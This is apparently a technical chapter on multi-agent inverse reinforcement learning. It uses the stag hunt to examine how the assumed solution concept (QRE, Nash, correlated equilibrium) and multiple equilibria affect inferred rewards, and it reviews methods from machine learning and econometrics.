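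A game can have more than one quantal response equilibrium (QRE) at the same temperature, as the stag hunt shows. At $\tau = 0.433$, a hunter whose partner chooses stag 80% of the time gains 0.6 by choosing stag, and so chooses it 80% of the time. If the partner chooses stag 50% of the time, the hunter gains nothing by choosing it and does so 50% of the time. If the partner chooses stag 20% of the time, the hunter loses 0.6 by choosing it and does so 20% of the time. All three are QREs. There are none in which the hunters' probabilities differ, because the hunter with the less reliable partner would have to be more likely to choose stag, and a less reliable partner makes a hunter less likely to choose it.

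The extra equilibria appear below a temperature of 0.5 because the hunters then respond more strongly to each other. Near 50%, a small change in the partner's probability changes the hunter's own by $1/(2\tau)$ times as much, which is more than the original change when $\tau$ is below 0.5. If both hunters start slightly above 50%, each will therefore keep raising their probability in response to the other until they reach the upper equilibrium. Players who make few enough mistakes for their behaviour to look purposeful often have temperatures below 0.5.

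The log-odds formula doesn't need a unique equilibrium, because it uses only each agent's response to the policies it faced. Several equilibria can even help. If the observer sees the same hunters settle at 80% in one season and 50% in another, the two records give the two equations that identify $x/\tau$ and $y/\tau$.

Even an observer who recovered $x = 1$, $y = -1$ and $\tau = 0.433$ exactly could predict the wrong behaviour, because they could compute a QRE of 20% when the hunters play 80%. The same risk affects any inference algorithm that solves the game for each candidate reward and compares the solution with the data.

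### Responding to actions instead of policies

In 2019, Yu and colleagues used a related solution concept that always gives a single joint policy. They wanted to find the rewards that make the demonstrations most probable, which requires knowing the probability of each joint action under any given rewards. A QRE doesn't give these probabilities directly, because it is defined by a set of equations that may have several solutions.

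Yu and colleagues instead use the logistic stochastic best response equilibrium. It comes from a process in which the agents take turns revising their actions. Each agent looks at what the others are currently doing and picks a new action by the logit formula, using its payoff against those actual actions instead of its average payoff. Repeating this many times produces a stable long-run distribution over joint actions, which is unique because the process can reach every joint action from every other. For a Markov game, they apply the same procedure in each state, working backwards from the last round.

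In the stag hunt at $\tau = 0.433$, a hunter chooses stag 91% of the time when its partner is currently hunting stag, and 9% of the time when its partner is hunting hare. In the long run, both hunt stag on 45% of mornings, both hunt hare on 45%, and they choose different animals on the rest. They coordinate more often than in the 80% QRE, where they choose the same animal 68% of the time.

The hunter's log-odds of hunting stag then give $x/\tau$ on mornings when the partner hunts stag and $y/\tau$ on the other mornings, so a single record identifies both. But the hunters move simultaneously, so neither sees the other's choice. If each independently hunts stag 80% of the time, it does so just as often when its partner hunts stag as when its partner doesn't, and the same calculation gives $x = y = 0.6$. The observer would conclude that neither hunter cares what the other does.

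The long-run distribution usually has no simple formula, so Yu and colleagues maximise a pseudolikelihood, the product of the probabilities of each agent's action given the state and everyone else's actions. Each factor has the logit form and depends on only one agent's reward. They prove that with unlimited data this gives the same rewards as maximising the true likelihood, if the demonstrations come from their equilibrium.

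Their algorithm, MA-AIRL, approximates this with neural networks. Like MAGAIL, it trains imitating policies against classifiers, but the classifier for agent $i$ has the special form

$$D_i(s,a) = \frac{\exp f_i(s,a)}{\exp f_i(s,a) + q_i(a_i \mid s)},$$

where $q_i$ is the imitating policy and $f_i$ is a function that the algorithm learns. After perfect imitation, the classifier gives every action a score of one half, as in MAGAIL. But the formula then requires $f_i = \log q_i$, so $f_i$ still shows which actions the agent favours. To separate the reward from potential shaping, the algorithm writes $f_i$ as a reward estimate plus a shaping term and learns the two parts together.

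Yu and colleagues tested MA-AIRL on simulated particles moving in a plane, with 200 demonstrations of 50 steps each. In one task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. The demonstrators' average return was −43.2, compared with −47.5 for MA-AIRL, −52.8 for MAGAIL and −391.3 for random policies. In another task, a speaker guided a listener to a landmark, and MA-AIRL and MAGAIL both came within 0.1 of the demonstrators' return of −12.7.

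In the competitive game Keep-Away, the correlation between the inferred and true rewards, averaged over the two agents, was 0.69 for MA-AIRL and 0.45 for MAGAIL. In the landmark task, MAGAIL's correlation started high and dropped steeply during training, while MA-AIRL's stayed high. These were the first results of their kind on games with continuous states and unknown transitions, which the earlier methods based on tables and linear programs couldn't handle. But the correlations are between total rewards over whole runs of play, so a method could score well and still be wrong about how an agent would respond to a partner that behaved differently.

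### The shape of the noise

The logit formula is one of many models of mistakes. In McKelvey and Palfrey's general definition of a QRE, each player adds a random error to the expected payoff of each action and picks the action with the highest total. The logit formula follows if the errors are independent draws from the extreme value distribution.

*On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2008), by Philip Haile, Ali Hortaçsu and Grigory Kosenok, shows that a QRE can explain any behaviour in any single one-round game, even when the payoffs are known, if the observer may choose the distribution of the errors freely. For example, suppose a hunter with an 80% partner goes for stag only 30% of the time, although stag is better by 0.6 on average. A logit model with the true payoffs can't produce this behaviour, because it always makes the better action more likely. A different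 error distribution can. If the hunter's error favours hare by 0.7 on 70% of mornings and stag by 1.63 on the other 30%, the errors average to zero and the hunter chooses hare 70% of the time.

When the payoffs are known, the logit form limits which action frequencies can be a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). In the inverse problem the payoffs are unknown, so the observer can fit any frequencies exactly by setting each action's average payoff to $\tau$ times the logarithm of its probability. A single record of independent play therefore can't refute the logit QRE model, as long as every action appears at least once.

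Data from several partners can refute the quantal response model, if the observer assumes that the hunter's payoffs and temperature stay the same. The hunter's choices with the 80% and 50% partners determine $x/\tau$ and $y/\tau$, and these values predict that the hunter will go for stag 20% of the time with a 20% partner. A rate of 60% with that partner would contradict the model. The zero-sum methods allow the same kind of check whenever there are more equations than weights, because the equations may then have no exact solution.

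The sizes of the inferred payoffs also depend on the logit form. Suppose one hunter goes for stag 80% of the time and another does so 98% of the time. Under the logit formula with equal temperatures, the second hunter's average gain from choosing stag is 2.8 times the first's. With normally distributed errors, the ratio would be 2.4. Both hunters prefer stag under either model, but the gap between the two models' estimates widens as mistakes become rarer.

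## What multiple equilibria do to the inferred rewards

If two hunters play an exact Nash equilibrium and both go for stag every morning, the observer learns only that $x \ge 0$, so many rewards fit the record. Even if the observer knew the true values, $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, it couldn't be sure what the hunters would do in a new season, because both going for hare is also an equilibrium under the same reward.

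More data doesn't help with either problem while the agents keep playing the same equilibrium. The problems also compound, because an observer often wants to use the inferred reward, for example to train new agents, and so solves the game for an equilibrium. The solver may return an equilibrium that the original agents never played, and the record contains no evidence about how good it is.

### Rewards that create new equilibria

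Freihaut and Ramponi construct a game to show how severe this problem can be. Two agents each choose A or B once, and their choices determine what they earn on that step and on every later one. The table lists agent 1's reward for the first step, followed by agent 2's. Later rewards are the same for both.

| Choices (agent 1, agent 2) | True first rewards | True later reward per step | Inferred first rewards | Inferred later reward per step |
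| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, A | 3, 2 | 1 | 2, 2 | 1 |
| A, B | 0, 0 | 0 | −1, 2 | 1 |
| B, A | 0, 0 | 0 | 2, −1 | 1 |
| B, B | 2, 3 | 1 | −2, −2 | −1 |

In the true game both agents want to match, and the pure equilibria are (A, A) and (B, B). The observer sees (A, A) and infers the rewards on the right. These rewards are feasible because neither agent would gain by switching to B alone. But they also make (A, B) and (B, A) equilibria, and (B, B) is no longer one.

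If new agents train on the inferred reward and settle on different choices, they earn nothing in the true game. Either agent could have switched and earned 2 or 3 immediately, then 1 on every later step. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the later rewards add up to 99 after discounting, so the Nash gap is 101 or 102. In general the gap is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, the discounted total of losing 1 on every step. With bounded rewards no Nash gap can grow faster than that, so even perfect knowledge of one equilibrium may give no useful guarantee about a policy trained on the inferred reward.

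Freihaut and Ramponi state this result for any algorithm that returns a non-constant reward, but their proof considers one unfavorable choice of reward from the feasible set. The proof works because of a tie under that reward, where an agent whose partner plays A does exactly as well with B as with A. If the agent did even slightly better with A, the mismatched choices would no longer be equilibria.

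In larger games, the problem can arise without ties. Suppose each hunter can also stay at home, which gives a reward of 0. If the data contain only joint stag hunting, a feasible reward function can give both hunters a high reward when one hunts hare and the other stays at home. That outcome is then an equilibrium of the inferred game, although in the true game the hunter at home would gain 1 every morning by hunting hare. If each agent has five actions, both agents' actions differ from the observed equilibrium in 16 of the 25 joint actions, and a feasible reward function can make any of these 16 a new equilibrium.

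Freihaut and Ramponi also give two feasible rewards for hunters who always go for stag. In the first, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they hunt different animals and −1 if both hunt hare. In the second, each hunter again gets 2 if both hunt stag, but gets −10 if both hunt hare. If they hunt different animals, the stag hunter gets −1 and the hare hunter gets 2.

| Reward | $x$ | $y$ | Pure equilibria |
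| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True stag hunt | 1 | −1 | Both stag, both hare |
| First example | 2 | 1 | Both stag |
| Second example | 0 | 9 | Both stag, or one of each |

Their experiment comparing Nash and QRE data used the opening choice of the A/B game. In each run, they compared the pure equilibria under the inferred reward with those under the true reward, then picked an equilibrium at random and measured its Nash gap in the true game. The rewards inferred from Nash equilibria created new equilibria that a deviating agent could exploit, while the rewards inferred from QREs did not.

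With two actions per agent, a new pure equilibrium can arise only from a tie or from observing the mixed equilibrium. Observing the mixed equilibrium doesn't show whether the agents want to match or mismatch.

An earlier version of the paper shows how a QRE can settle this question. Freihaut and Ramponi consider two hunters with the same payoffs but temperatures of 2 and 1, who go for stag 78% and 89% of the time. (The paper gives the first temperature as 0.5, which fits its numbers only as an inverse temperature.) The log-odds give

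$$0.89x + 0.11y = 2.58, \qquad 0.78x + 0.22y = 2.14,$$

so $x$ is about 3 and $y$ about −1. This takes a lot of outside knowledge, because the observer has to know both temperatures and that the payoffs are the same. If the temperatures were also equal, both hunters would go for stag equally often and the two equations would be identical.

### Fitting every equilibrium

Freihaut and Ramponi propose a stricter feasible set, which contains only rewards that support *every* equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, the three equilibria together require $x \ge 0$, $y \le 0$ and $y = -x$. Apart from the zero reward, only the true values of $x$ and $y$ and their positive multiples remain. The mismatched equilibria disappear, because each hunter now strictly prefers to do what its partner does. (The printed definition uses a strict inequality, which no mixed equilibrium can satisfy, so it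 needs a weak one.)

Fitting the reward to every true equilibrium guarantees that the inferred game keeps them all, but it may also have others. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so mutual betrayal is the only equilibrium. A reward that fits this equilibrium can still make mutual loyalty a second one.

The observer also has no practical way to find all the equilibria. Computing them requires the true reward, which the observer is trying to infer, and is generally intractable even if the reward is known. The observer can't expect to see them all by waiting either, since agents who have settled into one equilibrium have no reason to leave it.

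They suggest that a future algorithm could instead look for a reward that makes the observed equilibrium the only one. New agents trained on such a reward would behave like the observed ones. But if the observed hunters always go for stag, the reward would need a positive $y$ for at least one of them, even though both true values are negative. The observer would then expect that hunter to keep going for stag after its partner switched to hare.

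An observer who can intervene could do better by taking one hunter's place, hunting hare for a season and seeing whether the other hunter follows, which would reveal the sign of $y$. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* develops this idea for repeated one-round games in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower responds with logit noise. In some games, a leader that observes only a single pair of policies risks a loss that no amount of data removes. If the leader chooses informative policies, its loss can shrink roughly in proportion to $d/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ rounds, where $d$ is the number of unknown reward weights. No method can improve on the $1/\sqrt{K}$ rate in the worst case. The guarantee assumes that the follower responds to each policy without trying to mislead the leader.

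### Data that mix several equilibria

Many records combine several groups of agents, or one group over a long period. Suppose 80% of episodes end with both hunters going for stag and 20% with both going for hare, because different pairs have settled into different equilibria. An observer who counts each hunter's actions separately sees stag 80% of the time. If the observer takes this for a single mixed Nash equilibrium, the indifference condition is again $0.8x + 0.2y = 0$, or

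$$4x + y = 0.$$

For the true reward, $4x + y = 3$, so the observer rules it out, and more data of the same kind will make the observer more confident. With $x$ fixed at 1, it would infer $y = -4$. It would then expect a hunter whose partner goes for stag 70% of the time to choose hare, because $0.7 - 0.3 \times 4 = -0.5$. The real hunter would gain 0.4 by choosing stag.

The observer can avoid this mistake by using the joint record and assuming a correlated equilibrium. The record then implies only $x \ge 0$ and $y \le 0$, as it did for the hunters who followed the weather, and the true reward satisfies both. The assumption holds because a mixture of Nash equilibria is always a correlated equilibrium, with the choice of equilibrium as the signal. The observer can also see from the joint record that the hunters aren't choosing independently, since they always choose the same animal.

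In a game with several states, the error can distort the constraints even in states where all the groups behave alike. This is because the observer uses the estimated policy to predict where play goes next and how much each state is worth, and an average of two equilibria is a policy that no group follows.

### How economists estimate games with several equilibria

Economists have the same problem when they infer firms' costs from decisions to enter or leave a market. If several equilibria are possible for given costs, the costs alone don't determine how likely the observed decisions were. Aguirregabiria and Mira point out in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Games* (2007) that maximum likelihood would require computing every equilibrium for every trial value of the costs.

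The researcher first estimates from the data how each firm acts in each state. In equilibrium, firms predict their rivals correctly, so these estimates also describe what each firm expects its rivals to do. With its expectations fixed, a firm has a unique best response, and the researcher can look for costs that make the observed behaviour a best response. *Estimating Dynamic Models of Imperfect Competition* (Bajari, Benkard and Levin, 2007) does this by minimising violations of the equilibrium inequalities, which avoids having to compute an equilibrium.

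This approach assumes that a single equilibrium generated the data. Bajari and colleagues show that, under this assumption, the estimates approach the true values as data accumulate, even if those values also allow equilibria that nobody played. If the assumption is false, the method can fail, as it does for the pooled hunters. Suppose each town has room for only one of two supermarkets, and each chain has taken half the towns. A researcher who pooled the data would infer that each chain expects its rival to enter half the time, when in every town each chain knows exactly what the other will do. A weaker assumption allows different equilibria in different groups of towns, provided the researcher knows which group each town belongs to.

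The method is also imprecise in small samples, because errors in the estimated behaviour carry over to the estimated costs. Aguirregabiria and Mira therefore repeat the procedure, using the estimated costs to update the firms' predicted behaviour and then estimating the costs again. But Pesendorfer and Schmidt-Dengler (2010), in *Sequential estimation of dynamic discrete games*, give an example in which the repeated procedure may miss the true values even with unlimited data. Updating by best responses has trouble reaching some equilibria, such as the stag hunt's 50% QRE, from which hunters drift away.

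Researchers can partly check the assumption. In *Pooling data across markets in dynamic Markov games*, Otsu, Pesendorfer and Takahashi (2016) propose three tests of whether markets are alike. The first compares firms' choices and the state transitions, the second compares the long-run distribution of states, and the third compares the distribution of states that follows a given starting state. Otsu and colleagues explain that a rejection means researchers can't pool the markets, while a pass is only supporting evidence.

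Suppose the observer has ten mornings of data for each of 100 pairs of hunters, and 20 pairs always hunt hare. If every pair had an independent 20% chance of hunting hare each morning, the chance of a given pair hunting hare on all ten would be about one in ten million, so the test would easily reject that explanation. But if every pair switched between the two equilibria from morning to morning, all the pairs would look alike and the test would not reject it.

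A rejection doesn't show that the markets play different equilibria either, because the markets might have different payoffs. An earlier version of the paper, *Testing Equilibrium Multiplicity in Dynamic Games*, presented the procedures as tests for a single equilibrium. The published version's claim about pooling is easier to defend. In simulations, the test based on the long-run distribution detected differences well even with few markets and short records.

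Researchers can also make no assumption about which equilibrium the agents play, and accept a set of possible parameters instead of a single estimate. Elie Tamer analysed two-player games this way in 2003. Suppose payoffs vary between pairs of hunters, and one candidate for the parameters implies that in 30% of pairs stag is the better choice whatever the partner does, in 10% hare is, and in the remaining 60% both equilibria exist. Between 30% and 90% of pairs would then hunt stag, depending on what the 60% do. An observed share of 80% fits this candidate, but would rule out one that implied at least 85%. The researcher keeps every candidate whose range contains the observed share. Tamer also gave conditions under which the data narrow the set to a single value. Bajari and colleagues' method can produce bounds of this kind with little change.

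Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss avoided the problem in some markets by predicting only the number of firms that enter. If a firm's profit depends only on how many rivals it has, that number is the same in every equilibrium, though which firms enter can differ. As Aguirregabiria and Mira note, this condition excludes markets in which firms have different costs or sell different products.

### What selection rules add

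A selection rule picks either one equilibrium of a known game or one reward from a feasible set. In both cases it adds an assumption that the data can't confirm.

One rule, which Lin and colleagues applied to correlated equilibria, is to assume that the agents play the equilibrium with the highest total payoff. This rule adds information about which outcomes the agents jointly prefer, but it misleads if they have settled on a worse equilibrium, such as both hunting hare. Groups can stay in a poor equilibrium when no member can gain by changing strategy alone.

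Maximum entropy, which Waugh and colleagues use for prediction, selects the most spread-out distribution that satisfies the constraints. For the true stag hunt with no record of play, that distribution gives each of the four joint actions a probability of one quarter. The players' predicted choices are therefore independent, so the prediction can miss coordination that people would achieve by habit or agreement. A record of past play corrects this to the extent that it constrains the prediction.

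Margin rules follow Ng and Russell in separating the observed behaviour from its alternatives. Freihaut and Ramponi use a version that draws a random reward for each agent and then finds the closest feasible reward with the largest margin. For hunters who always go for stag, this version leaves $y$ at its random starting value. If positive and negative values are equally likely, the inferred game has the "both hare" equilibrium only a quarter of the time, because that equilibrium requires $y$ to be negative for both hunters.

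The rule can still produce useful rewards. Freihaut and Ramponi tested it with two agents on a 3×3 grid. In the original grid, copying the agents' policies at first worked better than training on the inferred rewards. When they added an obstacle, the copied policy left one agent unable to reach its goal, while agents trained on the inferred rewards adapted. Each agent had its own goal, though, so the test depended less on coordination than a stag hunt would.

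Barbara and colleagues mention another option, the incenter, which is roughly the reward furthest from the boundaries of the feasible set. For hunters who always go for stag, it sets $y$ to zero. For the 80/20 joint record, it gives $y = -x$, which happens to be right, but it would give the same answer for any hunters who always chose the same animal as each other and sometimes switched animals. *MA-UITD* (2026) infers rewards from recorded social behaviour. It looks for one representative reward that makes the demonstrated actions more likely than the alternatives, and doesn't claim that this is the true reward.

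### Copying the agents instead

An observer who only wants new agents to behave like the old ones could copy the old agents' policies without inferring a reward. A perfect copy plays the same equilibrium, so the observer doesn't have to select one. In *Matching Multiple Experts*, Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) ask when a copy is also safe against an agent that deviates.

If the original agents visit every state, a copy that matches how often they take each joint action in each state reproduces their policies exactly and has a Nash gap of zero. Matching only how often they visit each state isn't enough. In one three-state game, the original agents earn an average of 2/3 per step. A copy visits each state as often as they do but takes different actions to move between states, and loses 1 per step. Its Nash gap is at least $(5/3)/(1-\gamma)$, or about 167 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

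Matching actions as well can fail if some states never appear in the record. The copied policy may behave badly in one of those states if a deviating agent can reach it, as in Tang and colleagues' example of the copied mediator. Bergerault and colleagues show that the Nash gap can again be of order $1/(1-\gamma)$. They also prove that computing the smallest possible Nash gap for a given copying error is PPAD-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely even for a fully known two-player matrix game.

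The guarantee is much better if each original agent had a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do. A deviating agent then can't do better than the original policy, which the copy already approximates, so it has nothing to gain by steering play into unfamiliar states. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in any agent's copied action probabilities, averaged over the states that the original agents visit. With $n$ agents and rewards between −1 and 1, the Nash gap is at most

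$$\frac{2n\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With two agents, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is 4, and the largest possible gap is 20. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the error $\epsilon$ must be below 0.005 for the bound to rule anything out.

Bergerault and colleagues extend the bound to other games by adding a term for how far an agent's best response moves when the others' policies change slightly. In the one-round stag hunt, small errors in copying "always stag" don't change the best response, because stag remains best until the partner hunts hare more than half the time. At the coin-toss equilibrium, even the smallest error makes hunting one animal strictly better, so the best response jumps. Adding an entropy bonus smooths these jumps, which should make copying safer.

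Dominance would also help an observer infer the reward. If the observer knew that always hunting stag was a dominant strategy, it could conclude that $y \ge 0$ as well as $x \ge 0$, without ever seeing a partner hunt hare. In the true stag hunt that conclusion would be wrong, because the best choice depends on what the partner does.

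## How the choice of solution concept changes the inferred rewards

Suppose two hunters each hunt stag on 80% of mornings and hare on the rest, choosing independently of each other. They both hunt stag on 64% of mornings, both hunt hare on 4%, and choose different animals on the other 32%. The rewards an observer infers from this record depend heavily on which solution concept the observer assumes.

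| Assumption | What the record implies | Inferred $x$, given $y = -1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A mediator maximises the total reward | $x = y$ | −1 |
| Nash equilibrium | $4x + y = 0$ | 0.25 |
| Correlated equilibrium | $4x + y = 0$ | 0.25 |
| Logit QRE, $\tau = 0.433$ | $4x + y = 3$ | 1 |
| Logit QRE, unknown $\tau$ | $4x + y > 0$ | more than 0.25 |

The true values, $x = 1$ and $y = -1$, make $4x + y$ equal to 3, so only the two QRE rows allow them. (The first row assumes that both hunters have the same payoffs. A mediator who uses all four joint actions must get the same total from each, which forces $x = y$.)

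Under Nash, a hunter who sometimes chooses hare must be indifferent between stag and hare, but under QRE the hare choices can be mistakes. The log-odds give $4x + y = 6.93\,\tau$, which becomes the Nash condition $4x + y = 0$ as $\tau$ falls to zero. Allowing approximate equilibria has a similar effect. The true hunter would gain 0.12 per morning by always choosing stag, so a tolerance of at least 0.12 keeps the true game among the candidates. At a tolerance of 0.12, the observer can infer little more than that $4x + y$ lies between −0.75 and 3.

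The inferred rewards also depend on which partner behaviour the observer compares each choice with. The loss that Feik and colleagues use scores each action against the others' actual actions. The true values give an average loss of 0.32 per morning, while $x = y = 1$ gives 0.20. The wrong values have a lower loss because the hunter usually chose stag even on mornings when its partner chose hare. But the hunter couldn't see its partner's choice, so its choices on those mornings aren't evidence of its preference.

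Nash and correlated equilibrium agree here because the hunters choose independently. The correlated equilibrium conditions are $0.64x + 0.16y \ge 0$ after a recommendation of stag and $0.16x + 0.04y \le 0$ after a recommendation of hare. Both left sides are positive multiples of $4x + y$, so $4x + y$ must be zero. The two concepts agree in any game with independent play, because the probability of an agent's own recommendation factors out of each constraint.

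### When the hunters' choices are linked

Now suppose that each hunter still goes for stag on 80% of mornings, but they both hunt stag on 70% and both hunt hare on 10%. The correlated equilibrium conditions become $0.7x + 0.1y \ge 0$ and $0.1x + 0.1y \le 0$. With $x$ fixed at 1, $y$ can be anything from −7 to −1, which just includes the true game. An observer who used only each hunter's separate stag frequency and assumed Nash would still infer $y = -4$.

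An observer who fits an exact correlated equilibrium, with no tolerance for sampling error, will get the sign of $x$ wrong about half the time if the hunters actually choose independently. When all four joint actions occur, the equilibrium conditions force $x$ to be zero or positive if the hunters match more often than independent choices would, and zero or negative if they match less often. For independent hunters, sampling error decides which of these the observer sees. Suppose a record of 100 mornings has the right 80% rates but contains six joint hare hunts instead of the expected four. With $x = 1$, the observer infers a $y$ between −4.7 and −2.3, which describes hunters who want to match. If the record contains two joint hare hunts instead, $x$ must be negative. Setting it to −1 gives a $y$ between 3.4 and 9, which describes hunters who want to chase different animals.

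### Five solution concepts in a grid world

Lin and colleagues developed a separate inference method for each of five solution concepts in two-player games:

- In a cooperative strategy, the players maximise their total value.
- An adversarial equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which neither player loses anything if the other changes its action.
- A coordination equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium that gives each player the highest payoff it could get anywhere in the game.
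- A utilitarian correlated equilibrium has the highest total value of all the correlated equilibria.
- A utilitarian Nash equilibrium has the highest total value of all the Nash equilibria.

In the stag hunt, hunting stag together is the coordination equilibrium. Hunting hare together is an adversarial equilibrium, because a hare hunter gets 1 whatever its partner does.

The cooperative, adversarial and coordination conditions are all linear in the rewards, and Lin and colleagues rely on results showing that a game has at most one solution of each type. Ties are an exception. When the reward is zero everywhere, for example, every joint policy satisfies all three sets of conditions. Uniqueness allows them to reuse the Bayesian method for zero-sum games, which picks, from the rewards that satisfy the conditions, the one closest to the prior's mean. If a game had several solutions, the observer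 would also need to know how likely the players were to settle on each.

No known linear condition guarantees that an equilibrium has the highest total value. For the two utilitarian equilibria, Lin and colleagues therefore impose the ordinary correlated or Nash constraints and add an objective that favours rewards under which the observed policy has a high total. If $V(s)$ is the players' total value under that policy, they solve

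$$\max \sum_s \big[V(s) - \lambda\,(u(s) - V(s))\big], \qquad u(s) \ge Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a) \ \text{ for every } a,$$

where $u(s)$ is also at least $V(s)$. The difference $u(s) - V(s)$ is the most that the players could add to their total by jointly choosing one different action and then returning to the observed policy. Without the first $V(s)$, the zero reward would be optimal. The program also has a penalty that favours rewards with many zeros. It makes it more likely that the observed equilibrium has the highest total under the inferred rewards, but doesn't guarantee it.

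Lin and colleagues tested every method except the adversarial one on two small grid games. Two agents move at the same time, bounce back if they collide, and earn 1 for reaching home. In one game the agents have separate homes. In the other they share a home, and each agent has a barrier below it that blocks half of its attempts to pass. For each solution concept, they used reinforcement learning to compute a policy of that type, then gave it to the method that assumes that concept. They compared the results with single-agent IRL, which treats the other player as part of the environment, and with Reddy and colleagues' method, which assumes Nash. The table gives the errors for both games after rescaling the rewards to run from 0 to 1.

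| Data | Matching method | Single-agent IRL | Reddy and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperative | 0.0015, 0.0002 | 0.061, 0.060 | 0.104, 0.106 |
| Coordination | 0.026, 0.026 | 0.409, 0.319 | 0.085, 0.083 |
| Utilitarian correlated | 0.0013, almost 0 | 0.287, 0.311 | 0.089, 0.083 |
| Utilitarian Nash | 0, 0 | 0.271, 0.283 | 0.104, 0.103 |

The last column suggests that these results are not strong evidence for using the right solution concept. Reddy and colleagues' method assumes Nash, yet it did no better on Nash data than on cooperative data, and slightly worse than on correlated equilibrium data. The utilitarian Nash method imposes the same Nash constraints and made no error, so the difference must come from how each method picks a reward from the feasible set.

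Lin and colleagues suggest that their results were good because moves in these games are free of noise, the policies were exactly the assumed equilibria, and the methods used strong prior information and tuned settings. The true rewards were also mostly zero, which the penalty favours. The rows aren't fully comparable, because in the coordination test the agents earned a reward only if they reached home simultaneously. Bergerson's 2021 review, *Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning: Suboptimal Demonstrations and Alternative Solution Concepts*, notes that the correlated and Nash methods performed about equally well and calls for further comparison.

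The adversarial method was tested on a simulated soccer game in which the demonstrators played a zero-sum equilibrium. The observer didn't know the game was zero-sum and assumed only that the equilibrium was adversarial, which was still correct because every zero-sum equilibrium is adversarial. The prior made a large difference. A player trained on the reward inferred with an informative prior won 24.9% of 5,000 games against a player with the true reward, and lost 24.9%. A player trained on the reward inferred with the weakest prior won none and lost 32.4%.

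Lin and colleagues also tested what happens when the observer lacks the policy in some states. They replaced the policy in randomly chosen states with uniformly random play, using the utilitarian Nash method on one of the grid games, which has 72 states.

| States replaced | Error |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.052 |
| 5 | 0.061 |
| 10 | 0.116 |
| 15 | 0.117 |

A single state caused almost half as much error as 15 states did. Under a Nash assumption, filling a gap with random play implies that the agent is indifferent between all its actions in that state, so it isn't a neutral choice.

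### Three estimators on the same data

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they apply methods that assume different solution concepts to the same data. Two of their three estimators assume a correlated equilibrium. One is the linear program of Bestick, Ratliff and colleagues, and the other is Aguirre Salazar and colleagues' own maximum likelihood method, which jointly fits the rewards and a mixture of the equilibrium polytope's corners.

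The third estimator assumes that both players respond to each other's previous action by the logit formula, and fits the resulting long-run frequencies. This resembles Yu and colleagues' process, except that the players revise their actions simultaneously instead of taking turns. One hunter's choice today depends on the other's choice yesterday, which depended on the first hunter's choice the day before. Choices made on the same morning therefore belong to separate chains, and in the long run they are independent. In the stag hunt at $\tau = 0.433$, hunters would choose the same animal on 91% of mornings if they took turns, but on only 50% if they revised simultaneously.

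If each hunter goes for stag 80% of the time, the simultaneous model also rules out the true stag hunt, because it predicts a rate of 50% at every temperature when $x = 1$ and $y = -1$. An observer who used it with $\tau = 0.433$ and $y = -1$ would infer $x = 1.63$. To get the reward right, the observer has to know what the agents are responding to as well as assume logit choice.

Aguirre Salazar and colleagues ran four experiments. One used a version of Chicken in which each player's reward has two unknown weights, and another used a simulated traffic junction with eight weights per driver. In both, they drew the data from the correlated equilibrium with the highest entropy. The table shows the average error in the weights.

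| Data | Samples | Correlated equilibrium, linear program | Correlated equilibrium, maximum likelihood | Logit dynamics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chicken | 500 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.155 |
| Chicken | 1,000 | 0.133 | 0.114 | 0.433 |
| Chicken | 2,000 | 0.126 | 0.084 | 0.131 |
| Traffic | 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.017 | 0.043 |

The best method assumes a correlated equilibrium and models sampling error. The linear program also assumes the right solution concept, but it did worse on the traffic data than the logit model, which assumes the wrong one. As in Lin and colleagues' results, the estimation method mattered at least as much as the solution concept.

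Some of these errors are large compared with those of a simple guess. Setting every weight in Chicken to 0.5 would give an error of 0.15, and at 2,000 samples only the maximum likelihood method did much better. In the traffic game, setting every weight to zero would give 0.125, little worse than the linear program's 0.111. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues link the logit model's poor result at 1,000 samples to a jump in its estimated rationality (the inverse of temperature), which makes the model more sensitive to sampling noise. Difficulty separating the weights from rationality may also have contributed, because the logit formula depends only on their product.

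The remaining two experiments measured how often each method predicted the drivers' actions correctly. When each driver followed a private signal recommending an action, the maximum likelihood method scored 86.4% and the linear program 41.8%. When the drivers had no signal, the logit model scored 72.6%, whether its rationality was fixed or estimated from the data. Aguirre Salazar and colleagues judge the correlated equilibrium methods unsuitable for these uncoordinated drivers, but give no scores for those methods. The maximum likelihood method did, however, put all its weight on the corner of the polytope that is a mixed Nash equilibrium, which correctly indicated that the drivers were acting independently.

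### Which concepts the data can refute

Lin and colleagues' claim that actions can't reveal the solution concept is only partly right, because actions can rule some concepts out. If the hunters each go for stag on 80% of mornings and choose the same animal on 80%, they match more often than the 68% that independence predicts. Over 100 mornings, independent hunters would produce a link this strong less than once in a thousand records. The observer can then reject any model in which the hunters choose independently given the recorded state, including Nash and QRE. (Unrecorded information or a mixture of several groups could also explain the link, so this isn't proof of a correlated equilibrium.)

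Observing independent play can't rule out correlated equilibrium, because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. In the stag hunt, every possible record of play fits a correlated equilibrium for some $x$ and $y$ that aren't both zero.

To tell Nash from QRE, the observer needs to see the hunter with more than one partner. Suppose the hunter goes for stag 80% of the time with a partner who also does so 80% of the time, and 50% of the time with a partner who does so 50% of the time. If the observer assumes exact Nash play, the hunter must be indifferent in both cases, which is possible only if $x = y = 0$. QRE fits both rates with the true payoffs. The order of the choices can also help, if the observer records more than the total frequencies. Under the simultaneous logit model, the true hunter chooses stag 91% of the time after its partner hunted stag and 9% of the time after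 its partner hunted hare, whereas in a QRE the previous day's choice makes no difference.

An observer cannot distinguish some explanations of behaviour, however long they watch. If the hunters always go for stag, they could be obeying a chief who maximises the total reward, playing the best Nash equilibrium, or playing a Nash equilibrium that is worse than another. The last two explanations differ only in the reward for an outcome that never occurs.

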